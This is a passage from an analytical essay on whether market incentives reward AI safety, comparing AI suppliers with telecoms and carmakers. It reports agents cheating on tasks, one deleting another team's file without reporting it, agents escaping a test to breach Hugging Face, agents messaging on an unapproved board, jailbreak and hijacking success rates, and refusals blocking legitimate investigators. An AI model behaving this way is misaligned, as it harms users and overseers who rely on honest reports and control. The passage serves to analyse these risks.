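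Even here, an agency depends on its supplier for some of its tools. Existing customers can start new fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's platform until 6 January 2027, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model. A user in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, reported that their choice was already limited to versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. OpenAI also planned to close its Evals platform, which developers used for testing, on 30 November 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Application firms can still write instructions, add filters and run their own tests. But those that want to retrain a model will increasingly need another supplier or an open-weight model. In Tsoy's terms, this raises the cost of adding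 k and so lowers k_m.

Other safety work has to happen before the application firm receives the model, or in places the firm cannot access. Only the developer can keep hazardous material out of the original training data. The application firm can later train the model to refuse questions about weapons, but removing what the model has learned is harder than leaving it out would have been. The developer also has to protect the weights of a closed model from theft. Only the developer can test for dangerous capabilities before anyone outside has access, and delay or cancel the release if it finds them.

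Application firms can only partly replace the monitoring for misuse done by the company that runs the model. A travel agency can block someone who uses its chatbot to write fraudulent emails, but that person can go to another application or buy access to the model directly. Someone who splits a project across several applications may look harmless to each firm. The company that runs the model can compare requests across its customers, which no single application firm can do.

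The economic model leaves out catastrophes. It assumes that accidents are frequent and fairly minor, increase in proportion to use, and steadily decrease with more data. A single attack with a weapon that a foundation model helped to design fits none of these assumptions, and its cost would not appear in a travel agency's cost per booking.

Bargaining can leave out harm to outsiders even when that harm is small and frequent. The parameter b counts only the application firms' own losses from accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. For a safeguard that protects only outsiders from fraud, b is zero, so k_m is also zero, and the developer cannot recover the safeguard's cost in fees however strong its bargaining position is. That would change if the agencies began to lose money from the fraud, for example because banks refused to process payments for any firm whose chatbot fraudsters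 had used.

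## Whether buyers have rewarded safer models

Application firms will pay more for a safer model only if they value the safety and can tell which model is safer. Surveys and purchasing rules suggest that many buyers care about some kinds of safety. Their purchases are harder to interpret, because models with weak safeguards have gained users quickly and the safest models are often also the most capable.

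### What buyers say and what they can check

Firms that use AI agents have reason to want safer ones. In a survey by the software company AvePoint, 88% of organisations reported at least one security incident involving an agent in the past year. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) cites the figure but cautions that AvePoint has a commercial interest in the problem. After an incident, an organisation might switch to a safer model, but it might also buy security software, give the agent less access, or change nothing.

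Users also complain in public. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, 17% of which involved destructive actions. An automated classifier rated most incidents negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and readers can't use them to compare developers without knowing how often people used each model. But the reports suggest that customers notice some safety failures, as the reputation argument requires.

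Good results in government evaluations could win a developer some federal business, provided that officials turn down models with bad results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate models during procurement for the government's USAi service.

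Private buyers may struggle to compare models even on kinds of safety they would pay for, such as resistance to attacks on agents. Agents read emails, websites and files, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of these. CAISI calls this agent hijacking and warns that a hijacked agent may leak its user's data or run malicious code. VentureBeat reports that the industry has no standard way to measure resistance to such attacks, so each developer uses its own test and the results aren't comparable.

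### Weak safeguards and rising use

DeepSeek's growth suggests that weak security doesn't necessarily deter users. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents built on US frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Yet downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model CAISI used for comparison.

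All of that growth came before CAISI published its results, so it does not show how buyers respond to a warning. But the warning evidently did not deter them for long, since DeepSeek had the two most-used models on OpenRouter by November 2026. Some buyers may have discounted CAISI's findings as political, because President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered the evaluations and the Commerce Secretary used this one to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek's newer models may also be more secure than those CAISI tested in 2025, though CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against Chinese developers, says Chinese models' safeguards are consistently weak.

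Price does not fully explain the growth either. In the 2025 tests, one US model matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average. That advantage had largely disappeared by spring 2026. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than comparable US models on most of the tasks CAISI measured. In 2025, many users probably wanted a model they could download and modify. Downloads are free, so they are a poor measure of what buyers will pay for.

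A model can also fail to catch on for reasons unrelated to safety. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was better at cyber and software tasks than earlier open-weight models. But a month after release, it had 10% as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and under 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. This may be partly because gpt-oss comes in a version small enough to run on a good laptop.

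CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests that safety may be improving faster for buyers than for everyone else. GLM-5.2 is a newer open-weight model that Z.ai, a Beijing company, released in June.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Whom good results mainly protect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking through hidden instructions | The buyer | Publicly known attacks never succeeded; against attacks tailored to the model, it did better than other open-weight models but worse than closed US ones |
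| Openly malicious hacking requests | Outsiders | Refused most |
| Building working software attacks, with no stated bad purpose | Outsiders | Never refused in ten tasks |
| Sensitive biology questions | Outsiders | Answered more often than US models, but less often than other Chinese models |

The pattern has an exception, since refusing most hacking requests also protects outsiders. CAISI notes that Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for hijacking or misuse safeguards, which is a further hint about what the company thinks sells.

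Open weights widen the difference between the two kinds of safety. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own servers can retrain it to stop refusing requests, but they have no reason to make it easier to hijack. Safety that users want therefore tends to last after the weights are public, but users can remove safety that only outsiders want.

### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own test results for models from many developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, which means completing a task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

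| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

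Buyers have a direct interest in this kind of safety. Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month and spends $20 finding and repairing the damage each time it cheats. At the rates in the table, Claude Opus 5.5 would cheat 41 times and the best of the open-weight models 166 times. The 125 extra incidents would cost the firm $2,500 a month, so the open-weight model would have to be at least $2.50 cheaper per task to be worth using. Real tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, which would make the difference smaller.

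The more honest models have sold better by revenue, but not by usage on OpenRouter. Open-weight models handle most of OpenRouter's tokens, although all four in the test cheated more than the leading closed models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, lists models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers. Anthropic, whose models cheated less, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while CAISI puts Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 at $105 million.

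The ranking also changes with the type of safety. Google's newest models did poorly on cheating compared with OpenAI's, but Faisal reports that they were among the hardest to hijack. An Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was hijacked within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. In an earlier hijacking contest that Gray Swan ran with 464 participants, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of 13 models to hijack. Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against it, compared with 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. The two tests used different methods, but Google seems to have improved a great deal relative to its rivals. Customers may have asked for this, but Google also uses Gemini in its own email and calendar services, where it would have to deal with hijacked agents itself.

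### Why a correlation would not settle it

Even if safer models always sold better, buyers might be choosing them for other reasons. Suppose one model completes 90% of a firm's tasks and cheats on 1% of them, while another completes 70% and cheats on 20%. Firms that care only about finished work would choose the first model, so sales would follow the same pattern as if they cared about honesty. Cheating fell from 14.1% in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% in Opus 5.5, but the newer model probably improved in other ways too.

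Higher sales could also lead to safer models, rather than the reverse. A developer with high revenue can afford more testing and safety researchers, even if its customers don't demand them. And some techniques improve both safety and usefulness, so a developer may get a safer model without trying to sell safety.

Price data also make it hard to isolate the effect of safety. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a post by whoisnnamdi, discusses a price analysis by Demirer and colleagues in which benchmark scores alone explained about 10% of the differences in price between models. Knowing which company had trained each model explained a further 13%, after allowing for several other features. Customers may therefore be paying for something about the developer that benchmarks don't capture, and a reputation for safety could be part of it. But the post lists safety policy as only one of several possible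 reasons, along with reliability, privacy, support and how well a model works with other software.

A better test would look at how buyers respond when they learn more about models that haven't changed, as they could when Gray Swan launched its tracker. If customers now leave Gemini 3.8 Flash faster than they leave similar models that scored well, its cheating rate is a plausible reason, but four days of data are too few to show whether this is happening.

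CAISI's DeepSeek report was an earlier change of this kind. It was published between August and December 2025, when open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell sharply. The timing is weak evidence that security concerns drove customers away, because developers released several popular closed models in those months, most open models weren't in the report, and the share later rose far above its old peak.

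OpenRouter's records show which models customers used, but not why they chose them. Large firms' direct contracts with developers would be more informative, especially if they include safety terms or show that a customer rejected a cheaper model on safety grounds, but these contracts are mostly private. An experiment could offer firms the same model with and without an extra safeguard, at different prices, and measure how much more they would pay for the safeguard.

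### When a safeguard costs the customer something

Customers may pay to avoid some safeguards. Suppose a model receives a million requests, including 100 attempts at fraud. A filter stops 90 of the frauds but also blocks 1% of the honest requests, or about 10,000. If each blocked request wastes 50 cents of a customer's time, the filter costs customers $5,000. If each fraud would have cost its victim $1,000, the filter saves outsiders $90,000. Society gains from the filter, but customers would be better off paying up to $5,000 more for a rival model without it.

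Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, after AI agents broke into its systems. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

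Another advantage of the switch was that none of the stolen passwords or attack data left Hugging Face's systems. But the team had been willing to use the commercial models, so those providers lost the work because their models refused. Despite its interest in open models, Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

The team probably gave up some capability by using GLM-5.2. On a test of building software attacks, it scored 21%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. Investigating an attack is a different task, so these scores are only a rough guide. CAISI also tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, and a stronger model doesn't help an investigator if it refuses to read the evidence.

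Hugging Face's case also shows that "safer" is too broad a word for what buyers want. The team needed a model that refused less, but one that resisted hijacking would also have been more useful, because an attacker's logs can contain hidden instructions for any AI that reads them. CAISI's measurements indicate that GLM-5.2 both refused less and resisted hijacking.

Developers can turn away fewer honest specialists, while still refusing strangers, by checking who their customers are. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified way round the safeguards. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. Such programmes work best for firms that apply in advance, since a company under attack can't wait for approval.

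Some users want no refusals at all. ThreatDown, another security vendor, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face labeled by their makers as free of guardrails, according to SecureWorld. People downloaded these models 22 million times in 30 days. The figure suggests a large demand for models without this kind of safety, although one user can download a model many times and plenty of users who dislike refusals have no criminal purpose.

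Limiting a release costs the developer sales. Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex software attacks by itself, only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Fasano and colleagues reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. The delay gave defenders a head start, but most of the people who benefit from more secure software paid Anthropic nothing for it.

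Monitoring for misuse can conflict with data protection, because a provider has to inspect its customers' requests to catch offenders. Buyers value data protection, and Hugging Face, for example, was glad that its data stayed in-house. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers gets that privacy, but the developer then can't monitor how the firm uses the model.

### Research with and without a paying customer

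The same division appears in the research that developers publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It then examines whether reputation, regulation or more useful products would give a company reason to fund each kind of research.

| Research area | Papers | Commercial reason to fund it |
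|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Strong: makes models more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) | 19 | Indirect: attracts researchers and may lead to better models |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | 10 | Strong: lets customers use models where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Mixed: helps a company show that its model is safe, but rewards easy tests |
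| Reducing a model's tendency to seek power | 3 | Weak: could make agents less useful |

About half of the papers were on human feedback or robustness, where safety and product quality overlap most. Only three papers in total were on models deliberately built to misbehave so that researchers can study them, risks from AI systems interacting with each other, or systems that are safe by design. Delaney and colleagues expected these three areas to stay neglected unless governments, charities or universities funded them. The count leaves out unpublished work, and companies may have good reason to keep research on resisting attacks secret.

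Events have since given companies more reason to work on at least two of these areas. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. This research is close to the study of deliberately misbehaving models, but it also concerns cheating, a fault that annoys customers. In the area of interacting systems, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board around the time of the Hugging Face breach.

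Recent public measurements mostly cover how models behave, not what companies spend on safety. Besides Gray Swan and CAISI, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to count how often models break the rules of its tests. It treats its counts as minimums because the monitor can miss some cheating. Such figures can show that a model has become safer, but not whether customer demand or regulatory pressure led to the improvement. Developers would have to publish their safety spending by type to show that.

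As models become commodities, developers are therefore most likely to keep investing in safety work that saves customers money. This includes making models answer accurately, complete tasks honestly, resist hijacking and protect data. It also includes some refusals, because a company that sells a talking toy bear does not want it to discuss knives with children. But developers' incentive to do even this work depends on whether buyers can measure the results.

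Few application firms have a commercial reason to pay for testing of weapons-related risks, monitoring of other firms' users or delayed releases. Yet some developers do such work well. In Gray Swan's tests, single attempts to get help from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded only 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% of the time for biological weapons. OpenAI probably paid for those safeguards for reasons other than sales to application firms, perhaps because it feared scandal or regulation.

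## Hidden suppliers in telecoms and vehicles

Telecoms and car manufacturing, two older industries, show what can happen when customers deal with a firm that depends on suppliers they never see. Mobile networks carry services that other companies sell, and most of a car is made up of parts from companies its driver could not name. Network operators lost the most valuable services to other firms and have left a security weakness unfixed since the 1990s. Carmakers kept most of the value in their industry and are held responsible for parts they did not make. Their checks catch many faults but missed Takata's defective airbags for years.

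### How network operators became carriers

Telephone companies used to sell the line and the call as one product. The internet separated them, because an internet connection carries any kind of data and anyone can sell a service over it without asking the network's owner. For example, operators used to charge for each text message, until apps such as WhatsApp began sending messages over the customer's data connection. When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for about $19 billion in 2014, the operators that carried its messages got none of the money.

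Narayanan and Kapur count telecoms among the industries whose builders rarely captured the value they created. During the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, they write, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Demand grew far more slowly. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), Coffman and Odlyzko of AT&T estimated that traffic was roughly doubling each year, less than people often claimed. At that rate, traffic grows 128-fold in seven years. The capacity figure probably includes everything the cables could have carried with the best equipment, not just the capacity that was switched on. But the surplus was still enormous, and sellers with that much spare capacity have a strong incentive to undercut each other.

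Telecom operators tried hard to avoid becoming "dumb pipes" but, according to Narayanan and Kapur, failed. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation more than the economics of infrastructure. If Kshirsagar is right, telecoms are a weaker precedent for AI, because regulators have not controlled the price of tokens or told developers which customers to serve.

Operators missed out on most of the value of the applications, but carrying them remained a good business. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile each made more than $10 billion in profit in 2024. Few firms can build a national mobile network, because it needs radio licences and tens of thousands of masts.

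### Failures that customers notice

Mobile subscribers know whom to blame when their phones stop working, because their operator bills them directly. On 22 February 2024, a configuration mistake took down AT&T's mobile network across the United States for at least 12 hours. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, counted 92 million blocked calls and more than 25,000 failed emergency calls to 911. AT&T restored service the same day, apologised and gave affected customers a $5 credit.

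Rules and contracts add to the pressure, and they work because anyone can tell whether a line is dead. American carriers must report to the FCC any outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes (30,000 people for 30 minutes, for example). They must also carry emergency calls from phones without a paid plan. A business customer's contract may promise 99.9% availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and a refund if the operator misses that target.

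### The weakness in SS7

Signalling System No. 7, or SS7, is the set of messages that older mobile networks use to find a phone, connect its calls and deliver its texts. When a British traveller lands in Kenya, the Kenyan network uses SS7 to check with the British network that the phone has a valid account, and to send it the information needed to route calls. The designers of SS7 assumed that only trustworthy operators would send such messages, so they gave networks no way to verify the sender. Someone with access can therefore pose as a foreign network and request a phone's location or redirect its texts.

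Criminals and spies both exploit weaknesses in SS7. In 2017 the German operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that thieves had intercepted the codes banks text to their customers and used them to empty accounts. A customer who was robbed this way would probably complain first to the bank, which chose to send the codes by text, and might never hear of SS7. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, told the FCC that surveillance-for-hire firms had built new tools to exploit the same weaknesses.

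Newer networks have not solved the problem. Phones on 4G and 5G often register on the older networks too, as a fallback. Diameter, the signalling protocol for 4G, supports encryption and can check a sender's identity. But in *Bad Connection*, Miller and Lange (2026) of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital surveillance, found that operators had largely failed to turn these protections on. Miller and Lange also linked one surveillance operation to more than 15,700 attempts to locate phones since October 2022.

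Some operators also made access easier by renting it out. Networks send SS7 messages to and from addresses called Global Titles, which look like ordinary mobile numbers. A British operator could lease some of its addresses to another company, such as one that sends appointment reminders by text. If that company used them to track people instead, the messages seemed to come from a respectable British network. Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, described British addresses as one of the most significant and persistent sources of malicious signalling in the world in *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025).

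The industry's trade association, the GSMA, advised its members against leasing out addresses and wrote a voluntary code for those that continued. Two years later, no operator that leased out addresses had signed it. Of the seven lessors Ofcom asked, four had not adopted the code, two had adopted parts of it, and one was still working on it. Even good controls had limits, since researchers had linked malicious traffic to the lessor whose checks seemed the most thorough.

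### Thin margins or weak attribution?

Thin margins do not explain the slow repair very well, because the operators that left SS7 exposed restore a failed network within a day with the same profits. Thin margins explain leasing even less well, because an operator that earned more from renting out addresses would have had more reason to continue.

The problems differ more in who gets hurt and whether that person can tell.

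| Failure | Who is harmed | Who notices | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network outage | Its own customers | Nearly everyone affected | Refunds, complaints, reports to the regulator |
| Weak defences let someone track its subscribers | Its own customers | Almost nobody | Usually none |
| A company that leases its addresses tracks people on other networks | Strangers | Sometimes a security firm | None from its customers |

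Weak attribution explains the second row. One tool that Miller and Lange analysed was a text message that would not appear on the phone's screen. It carried instructions for the SIM card to send back the phone's location in another hidden text. A firewall stopped this particular message, but if it had got through, the owner would have had no reason to complain or change operators.

Better attribution would help less in the third row's case. In 2023 the Citizen Lab publicly identified an address belonging to a Swedish provider as a frequent source of location tracking. Miller and Lange counted more than 1,700 further attacks from the same address between October 2023 and April 2025. They caution that an attack from an address does not prove that its owner took part. But naming the address evidently did not stop the attacks, and the people being tracked had no contract with its owner that they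 could cancel.

In April 2025, Ofcom banned operators from leasing out addresses, starting immediately for new leases and a year later for most existing ones. It explained that an operator that leases out an address is unlikely to suffer the resulting harm, so competition between operators gives it no reason to prevent that harm. An AI developer is in a similar position when a fraudster reaches its model through a reseller.

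SS7 also has a coordination problem that has little to do with blame. An operator that refused every message it could not verify would cut off its customers roaming on foreign networks that had not upgraded. Each operator therefore has to wait for the others, even if it wants to protect its subscribers.

American regulators have mostly relied on carriers' assurances. *Maybe the Phone System Surveillance Vulnerabilities Will Be Fixed* (Schneier, 2024) reports that the FCC asked carriers in March 2024 to describe their defences and any attacks since 2018. EFF, a digital-rights group, reports that the three largest carriers replied that their firewalls were working and no audit was needed. Kevin Briggs, a telecoms expert at the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, disagreed and described cases of people being tracked.

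In January 2025, after Chinese hackers broke into several American carriers, the FCC ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks. The FCC (2025) withdrew that ruling in November, calling it unlawful and ineffective, and pointed to steps the carriers had since taken. Meanwhile, senators were asking CISA to release a 2022 report on telecoms security. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report* (2025), an agency spokeswoman replied that the report was based on vulnerabilities dating back to the mid-1990s, which would mean operators had already had more than 25 years to fix them.

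### How carmakers kept control

Suppliers make about 70% of an average car, according to a figure cited in *Product Recall Contagion in the Supply Chain* (Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues, 2025). But *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs* (Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, 2015) reports that carmakers held between 70% and just over 80% of the industry's value from 1984 to 2004, even as they handed more and more work to suppliers. In computers over the same period, value moved from the firms that assembled the machines to specialist suppliers.

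Carmakers nearly gave up this position. In the late 1990s, Ford, Fiat and Chrysler planned to copy the computer industry by buying whole sections of a car, or modules, such as the dashboard, from large suppliers that would also design them. Suppliers liked the idea because they could charge more and perhaps sell the same module to several carmakers. Ford's purchasing staff worried about depending on a supplier with poor quality. A Toyota executive predicted in 1999 that rivals who bought modules would have quality problems. Fiat dropped the strategy by 2001, and Ford quietly closed its modularity task force in 2003.

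Jacobides and colleagues give several reasons why carmakers could change their minds. They had kept their own designs for most parts, so a supplier could not sell the same dashboard to everyone. They controlled the dealers and therefore the relationship with drivers. Developing a new model took four to six years, which left time to notice a mistake. Carmakers were also legally liable for defects and had to certify that their cars met safety rules, and suppliers did not want those responsibilities.

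Being responsible for the whole car therefore burdened carmakers but also gave them power over their suppliers. A carmaker that will have to pay for a faulty brake hose has a good reason to demand the right to inspect the factory that makes it. Carmakers also do most of the industry's research, including on parts they buy, because they think they have to understand a supplier's work to manage it.

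### Checking a part and paying for a recall

A supplier of brake hoses usually needs the carmaker's approval before shipping them in volume. Under a procedure that the big American carmakers standardised in the 1990s, the supplier submits its drawings, an analysis of how the hose might fail, measurements and test results from a trial production run, and sample hoses. The carmaker checks these against its specification. If the supplier later changes the material or moves production to another factory, it generally has to apply again. Auditors visit the factory to check that it still operates as the supplier described.

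Batch records limit the cost of a recall when faulty parts get into cars. They also let the carmaker identify and charge the supplier responsible, even if drivers have never heard of it. Suppose replacing a hose costs $80 per car and 100,000 cars have that type of hose. Recalling all of them would cost $8 million. If the records show that the fault affects only one batch, which went into 5,000 cars, the recall would cost $400,000. A contract might make the supplier pay three quarters of that, or $300,000. If the supplier had saved 50 cents per hose by using cheaper rubber, it would have gained only $2,500 on that batch.

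Carmakers cannot easily shift blame to their suppliers, at least with investors. In *The effects of regulatory investigation, supplier defect, and product age*, Astvansh and Eshghi (2023) found that a vehicle recall cut the carmaker's share price by an average of 0.22%, or about $81 million. They expected the drop to depend on whether a supplier had made the defective part, but it did not. A carmaker therefore has about as much reason to worry about its suppliers' mistakes as about its own.

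Suppliers also lose when a carmaker recalls vehicles, even if the fault is not theirs. Pupovac and colleagues looked at 27 recalls that each covered at least a million vehicles, excluding any that the press or the regulator had blamed on a supplier's part. Suppliers' shares still fell by 0.40% on average, and by more if the supplier relied heavily on that carmaker for sales. Investors presumably expected fewer cars to be sold. An AI developer with one very large customer might similarly have reason to care how that customer uses its model, but a developer with thousands of small customers would lose little if one of them left.

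### Takata

Takata, a Japanese company, made airbags for many of the world's carmakers, and few drivers knew its name. In the late 1990s it began using ammonium nitrate, a cheap explosive compound, to inflate them. Years of heat and humidity can break this compound down, so it burns too fast and the metal inflator bursts, throwing fragments at the driver. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States and lists at least 400 alleged injuries.

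Price competition helped spread the design. *The New York Times* reported in 2016 that General Motors had asked its existing supplier, Autoliv, to match Takata's cheaper inflator or risk losing the business. Autoliv's chemists studied the design and decided it was dangerous, so the company refused. General Motors then bought from Takata. It could compare the inflators' prices more easily than their safety.

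The carmakers' approval procedures relied on Takata's own tests, so they could not catch the company when it falsified the results. According to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion*, Takata admitted that it knew from about 2000 that some inflators did not meet the carmakers' specifications and that some had burst in tests. It sent the carmakers false reports that left out the failures, and continued to withhold the real results after people had died.

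The long delay also weakened the threat of losing customers. Honda, Takata's most important customer, dropped it as an airbag supplier in November 2015, about 15 years after the fraud began. In the earlier example, a margin of 20 cents was enough to keep a seller honest if buyers discovered neglect after a year. With a 15-year delay, the margin would have to be about $6.35, more than the $6 it costs to make the product properly, and few parts makers earn margins that large.

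When the penalty came, it was more than Takata could pay. IndustryWeek reported that Takata's shares fell 13.4% in a day on news of Honda's decision and a record fine from the regulator. At that price, the company was worth less than $1 billion. A few months later, Fortune (2016) put the worst-case cost of the recalls at about $24 billion. Takata agreed to pay $1 billion in criminal penalties, including $850 million for carmakers and $125 million for injured people who had not already settled. In the worst case, the $850 million would have covered less than 4% of the recall costs. Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017.

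Carmakers therefore paid for much of a fault they had not caused. They also had to find the affected cars, because NHTSA does not conduct recalls itself. The American recalls covered about 67 million airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers, and Claims Journal (2024) reported more than 100 million recalled vehicles worldwide. According to Consumer Reports, 4.8 million recalls were still outstanding in July 2026.

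### Firestone and Ford

Firestone's name was moulded into the side of every tyre it made. In the 1990s many of those tyres went on the Ford Explorer, a popular sport utility vehicle. The tread on some of them peeled off at speed, which could make the car roll over. Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres in August 2000, of which about 6.5 million were still in use. NHTSA eventually received reports of 271 deaths, nearly ten times the number it has confirmed for Takata's airbags in the United States.

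Putting the supplier's name on the part did not prevent the harm, because knowing who made a tyre is not enough to establish why it failed. A tyre can also fail because the driver hit something or let the pressure drop. Firestone blamed drivers, the Explorer's design, and Ford's advice to inflate the tyres to only 26 pounds per square inch. Ford replied that Explorers with Goodyear tyres had hardly any such failures. That comparison was about as close to a controlled test as data from ordinary driving could provide, but it could be made only after someone had collected the figures.

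Ford could have collected the evidence sooner if it had guaranteed tyres as it did other parts. Carmakers guaranteed nearly everything else on a new car, so repairs and complaints showed up in their records. But tyre makers guaranteed their own products, so the claims went to Firestone. Ford's engineers got hold of Firestone's data only in the summer of 2000, shortly before the recall. In this case, Firestone, the more visible supplier, kept more of the evidence to itself.

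The punishment was severe once it came. Bridgestone, Firestone's Japanese parent, lost more than half of its market value within four months. In May 2001 Firestone ended its relationship with Ford after almost a century, and said it was worried about the safety of the Explorer. The next day, Ford said it would replace another 13 million Firestone tyres, at a cost of $2.1 billion after tax. NHTSA later found a defect in many of the tyres and refused Firestone's request to investigate the Explorer. In 2005 Bridgestone paid Ford $240 million to settle the remaining dispute over the costs.

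Firestone let quality slip even though it had a strong reputation to lose. *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations* (2004), by the economists Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas, traces many of the bad tyres to a factory in Decatur, Illinois, during a bitter labour dispute in the mid-1990s. Defects were especially common when the company was demanding concessions and when replacement workers and returning strikers worked side by side. If the dispute caused the defects, Firestone's managers may never have weighed the savings against the company's reputation, because they did not see the danger. Concern for its reputation gives a firm a reason to prevent the failures it foresees, but doesn't help it foresee them.

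### Mobileye and Tesla

In the third case, the supplier, Mobileye, said it was leaving Tesla over safety. The Israeli company made the camera chips and software for the first version of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On 7 May 2016, a driver in Florida died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. Mobileye said its emergency braking was designed to prevent rear-end collisions and would not be able to detect vehicles crossing from the side until 2018.

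Mobileye announced in July that it would not supply Tesla beyond the current chip, and its shares fell about 8% that day. In September its chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters that Tesla had been "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Mobileye said it had warned Tesla in 2015 against letting drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla said instead that Mobileye had discovered Tesla was developing its own camera system and had tried to make Tesla stop.

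Both accounts could be true. A supplier that expects to lose a customer anyway gives up little by leaving first, and a public dispute over safety can also reassure other customers. Mobileye sold to more than 20 carmakers, which might have hesitated to buy from it if drivers associated its chips with fatal crashes. It was able to leave because those carmakers could not easily get what it sold elsewhere. The following year, Intel agreed to pay about $15 billion for the company.

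The departure did not obviously make Tesla's cars safer. When Tesla switched to its own software in October 2016, its new cars temporarily lacked some features that the older ones had, including automatic emergency braking. An AI developer that stopped supplying a careless application firm would have even less effect if similar models were available, since the firm could switch to one the same day. OpenAI suspended the teddy-bear maker FoloToy in this way, and the bear was back on sale after a week.

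### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

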